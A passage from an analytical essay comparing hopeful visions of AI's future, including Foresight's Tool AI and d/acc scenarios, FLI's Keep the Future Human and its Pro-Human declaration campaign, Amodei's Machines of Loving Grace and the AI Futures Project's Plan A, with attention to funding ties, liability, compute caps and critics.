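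FLI and Existential Hope are partly independent. They have separate staff and histories, and Foresight was writing scenarios long before FLI existed. On AI Pathways, though, a view they share is closer to one opinion than to two independent ones, because FLI people contributed to both scenarios and FLI funds the program that published them.

Duettmann and FLI's founders were already making similar arguments on the 2018 podcast, four years before the first known grant, so money can't explain why they agreed in the first place. It is more likely that FLI looked for people who shared its aims and paid them to do more. Funding may still influence which ideas a program develops next, even if the funder never asks for anything. FLI's list of 2025 grants includes an initiative called "Unmasking AI", with a note that FLI has no editorial control over its reporting. The entry for Existential Hope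 has no such note, but this isn't evidence of interference, since such assurances are customary in journalism and much less so for a program like Foresight's.

The list of contributors to AI Pathways is the best argument against treating it as the product of a single circle. Only four of the 26 people named had FLI or Foresight among their affiliations. Others worked at Google, DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research and several universities, and most had no obvious tie to either institute. The contributors gave interviews or commented on drafts, and outsiders can catch technical mistakes that a small group of friends would miss.

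But the outsiders can't be counted as supporters either. Foresight states that the scenarios are not endorsements or official positions of anyone on the list. Foresight chose the two futures itself, and Erkers and her co-author Linda Petrini wrote the scenarios. A contributor could have helped make the Tool AI scenario more accurate while thinking Tool AI unworkable. To learn whether the outsiders agreed with the programs, Foresight would have had to ask which future they preferred, ideally before showing them either one.

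## Which futures each effort favours

FLI and Foresight favour similar futures, in which AI speeds up science and medicine while people keep making the important decisions. The main difference is that Foresight presents its scenarios as possibilities to discuss, whereas FLI wants governments to outlaw the alternatives. Other hopeful accounts of AI describe systems that are much more autonomous.

### AI Pathways

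Foresight Institute thought discussion of AI's future had narrowed to AGI, short timelines and centralised control. For AI Pathways, it chose two other directions that people often mention but rarely work out in detail, and Petrini and Erkers developed each into a scenario that runs to 2035. The institute calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

In the Tool AI scenario, developers scale up tools instead of agents, which are systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step direction. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes these tools as often narrow in scope. The scenario works only if such tools can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI, and if nearly everyone who could build something more autonomous chooses not to.

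Work is one of its weak points, because tools can still automate many jobs. Petrini and Erkers expect poverty to remain a problem. In their scenario, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. One reader of the launch announcement was less worried, arguing that automating office work should increase demand for physical work, at least until robots can do it. But former office workers would also compete for those jobs, which would hold wages down.

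Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term, which is more support than the disclaimer about endorsements suggests. A reader's survey on the Effective Altruism Forum found much less support, with only one of 39 respondents in favour of banning AI agents. Part of the gap is due to the survey question, which implied a permanent ban. A member of the AI Pathways team replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage, after which people could still develop AGI when they were better prepared.

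The d/acc scenario relies more on building than on restraint. Communities install solar panels and batteries that earn money from the electricity grid in normal times and disconnect from it in a blackout. Container farms and seed cooperatives back up large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets. Petrini and Erkers made the energy projects profitable so that the projects could spread without much idealism. They also foresaw that rich communities would be able to afford several days of backup power and poor ones would not.

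The reader doubted several of these details, objecting that batteries that last for days are still very expensive, farming under artificial light is inefficient, and most scientists would rather specialise. The cost objection is the most serious because the scenario depends on profit. If backup systems lose money, only communities that can afford the loss will build them, and the inequality that Petrini and Erkers feared will get worse.

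Still, d/acc has the large advantage of protecting those who adopt it even when others don't. A town with its own backup power is safer even if no other town has any, but a company that uses only AI tools is still exposed to everyone else's agents.

The Metaculus questions about milestones in the two scenarios stay open for forecasts until 2030. The forecasts will be hard to interpret, because a low probability for a Tool AI milestone could mean that forecasters think the technology won't work or that they don't expect anyone to choose that path. Since each scenario is supposed to be plausible only under certain conditions, it would be better to ask forecasters how likely each milestone is if those conditions hold.

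Foresight Institute's interests extend beyond AI, nanotechnology and space. The podcast feed that carries its *Will AI replace us or help us thrive?* also has talks on longevity, climate change and connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) from the institute's December 2025 conference.

### What FLI wants people to build

In August 2025, the month Foresight launched AI Pathways, FLI released Tomorrow's AI, a set of 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. FLI's preference is clearer in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by its chief executive, Aguirre. It calls on governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and encourage Tool AI instead.

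Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with all three, at or above the level of the best people, could replace people altogether. Tool AI does not combine all three. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go brilliantly but does nothing else, and a bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous than those with one, so he would allow them with greater care.

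To keep the gates closed, governments would make companies account for the computing power they use to train and run AI, and would cap it. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm their systems cause even if they hadn't been careless. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before release. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

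In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says control means that people make the key decisions and that anything a system does by itself comes with a guarantee, which is a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The probability matters because small risks add up. If an assistant makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks a day, they should expect 100 such mistakes daily.

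The best reason to believe such a number would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the program down. AI is now very good at writing proofs, which makes this approach more practical than it was when Aguirre suggested it. But a proof only covers what somebody has defined exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of doing no harm.

Aguirre also has an economic reason to stop at tools. He cites work by Anton Korinek and colleagues, who found that wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, but collapse once it takes over too much. Even with the gates closed, he expects AI to displace many workers over a number of years, and thinks some form of universal income or assets will probably be necessary.

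He admits that Tool AI would take longer to cure diseases, but he thinks the delay is worth accepting because we could lose everything through a mistake with superintelligence. If we wait, he says, almost everyone would still get the benefits later. That depends on how long the wait is, because around 60 million people die every year and a delay of decades would exclude many people alive today.

On who should own AI, Aguirre and the supporters of d/acc both want to spread power but disagree about how. Aguirre recommends d/acc's defensive technologies but opposes releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, because users can strip out the safety measures. He prefers public or nonprofit developers, funds that pay citizens a share of AI profits, and assistants with a legal duty to their users. These would spread the benefits of AI more widely than the ability to change it. A supporter of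 d/acc could reasonably object that whoever decides which models are safe to release would then hold a great deal of power.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

The main objection to Tool AI is that customers would rather have agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action and dangerous if it had to consult someone before braking. Aguirre himself points out that an autonomous system could work at 50 times human speed, while one that keeps asking for approval works at its user's pace. He finds that speed alarming, but a company might see it as a reason to buy the agent.

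In July 2025 he said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI* (2025) that intelligent, general systems lacked autonomy, but by late 2026 agents were doing long software jobs with little supervision. Choosing Tool AI now means restricting products that people already use, which is politically much harder than declining to build them.

It is also hard to keep a capable tool from becoming an agent, as Aguirre concedes in a footnote. Someone can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use models as well as which models companies build.

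One solution is to allow some autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks grow as users give up more control, but they oppose only full autonomy. Aguirre's definition of control also allows agents that act within guaranteed limits. It is easier to imagine this version of Tool AI succeeding, but it replaces a clear limit with a matter of degree, and companies would have strong reasons to push for a little more autonomy.

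Aguirre agrees that the market mostly favours autonomy. Small specialised models are cheaper to run, which gives developers some reason to build tools instead of agents, but he expects the law to give them a stronger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would earn its developer $100 million and do $40 million of damage to other people, while a tool would earn $80 million and do $5 million of damage. A developer who pays for none of the damage builds the agent. Under strict liability, the developer would keep only $60 million from the agent. Aguirre would exempt makers of more controllable systems from strict liability, so a careful developer could keep the full $80 million from the tool.

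Liability would work for ordinary harms, provided that victims can trace them to the developer. It would work badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage. Aguirre therefore adds caps on computing power as a backstop, but these require the United States and China to agree. He hopes that each will conclude, for selfish reasons, that it could not control a superintelligence, but the race will continue if either government thinks it could.

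### From visions to a campaign

Tool AI therefore needs political support, and in *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre called political and social will the missing ingredient. FLI has since sought that support. A coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to agree on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out in March. The declaration has 33 principles on matters such as human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability, as Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. They include denying AI legal personhood, telling people when they are dealing with a bot, and holding executives criminally liable for certain serious harms.

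By July, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, and include trade unions and evangelical leaders. FLI also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, nearly as much as it spent on all its grantmaking in 2024.

In May, Aguirre published A Better Path for AI, a series of essays on how to put the principles into practice. The announcement, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, promises Tool AI that is "economically competitive". By Aguirre's own account of the market, Tool AI would mostly be competitive only after the law made autonomy more expensive.

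Some of FLI's vision work has become campaigning. FLI includes the declaration in its list of Futures work. The site menu on the page for FLI's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026) puts the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington, under both Communications and Futures. The program still does other work, such as "AI Vs Cancer", a March entry in the same Futures list.

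FLI argues for the change on the grounds that AI already affects millions of Americans, while the debate about it takes place in Washington and Silicon Valley. It also believes that most voters are on its side. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. But the poll had voters choose between opposing statements, and an attractive alternative to human control is hard to word. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters would give up for human control, such as a faster cure or an agent that does their paperwork.

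If the law will decide whether Tool AI succeeds, persuading voters is probably a better use of money than another worldbuilding contest. But a coalition has to avoid the disagreement that is useful in an exercise like AI Pathways, which asks readers which future they would most want to help bring about. The declaration avoids it partly by concentrating on what AI and its makers must not do, so Bannon and Rice can both sign without agreeing on what a good 2045 would look like.

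### Three visions from outside the programs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a good future with much more autonomous AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running. He thought they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also hoped for great advances in mental health and in reducing poverty, and wanted a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this future.

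Aguirre argues that nobody needs a million digital geniuses, because AI tools could help the millions of human ones who already exist. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about what holds research back. If slow experiments are the main constraint, tools may do nearly as well as autonomous scientists. But if research lacks good ideas and people to pursue them, Amodei's systems would be much faster, and human supervisors would soon become the bottleneck.

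Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation that the group considers plausible enough to aim for. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Instead, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI. They spend a cautious decade learning to align AI and spreading power over it widely, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

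This is slow only by comparison, since Rodriguez and Cox write that economic growth would still roughly double every year. Taken literally, growth that started at 3% a year would reach 96% in the sixth year. Plan A and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both depend on an agreement between the same two governments. Plan A has a date for superintelligence, while Aguirre would wait until people know how to build it safely and humanity as a whole has decided to build it, which might never happen.

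*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), one of the "Better Futures" essays from the research organisation Forethought, is about improving the future on the assumption that humanity survives. This could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 20 out of a possible 100 units of value. The expected value of the future is 18. Making survival certain would add 2, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72. Knowing how to do that is harder, and Forethought presents its suggestions as potential actions that it has not vetted deeply.

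The "Better Futures" essays offer actions instead of a single world, so they don't fit into the comparison below.

| Vision | How autonomous AI becomes | Who controls it | Technologies it stresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI scenario | Limited | Human users | Narrow AI for science | Possibility |
| d/acc scenario | Not the central question | Many communities | Local energy and food, privacy, defence | Possibility |
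| *Keep the Future Human* | Short of AGI, at least for now | Governments set limits on developers | Tool AI, secure chips, proofs of safety | Recommendation |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Works alone for days or weeks | A coalition of democracies leads | Biology and neuroscience | Hopeful possibility |
| Plan A | Superintelligent in 2040 | The US and China at first, then many more people | Verification and alignment | Recommendation |

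### Are hopeful visions a distraction?

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, objects that extreme optimists and pessimists drive too much of the debate about AI's future (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). Some technology executives and scientists say AI will save humanity, and others say it threatens humanity's existence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but think that weak reasoning about superintelligence gets in the way of effective governance. They want more attention to who is accountable for AI.

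This criticism is serious when applied to hopeful visions. A story about 2045 doesn't oblige anyone to do anything today, and that complaint can be made about most of the contest worlds and much of AI Pathways. A company that promises to end disease may also find it easier to put off questions about the harm its products are doing now.

Aguirre's essay is less open to it, because most of his proposals are about accountability. He wants developers to pay for harm, laws to ban AI that impersonates people, and assistants to be incapable of secretly working for the company that made them. His plan also shows why rules need to be based on some picture of the future, since strict liability for autonomous systems makes sense only if lawmakers have already decided that a world of AI tools would be better than a world of AI agents.
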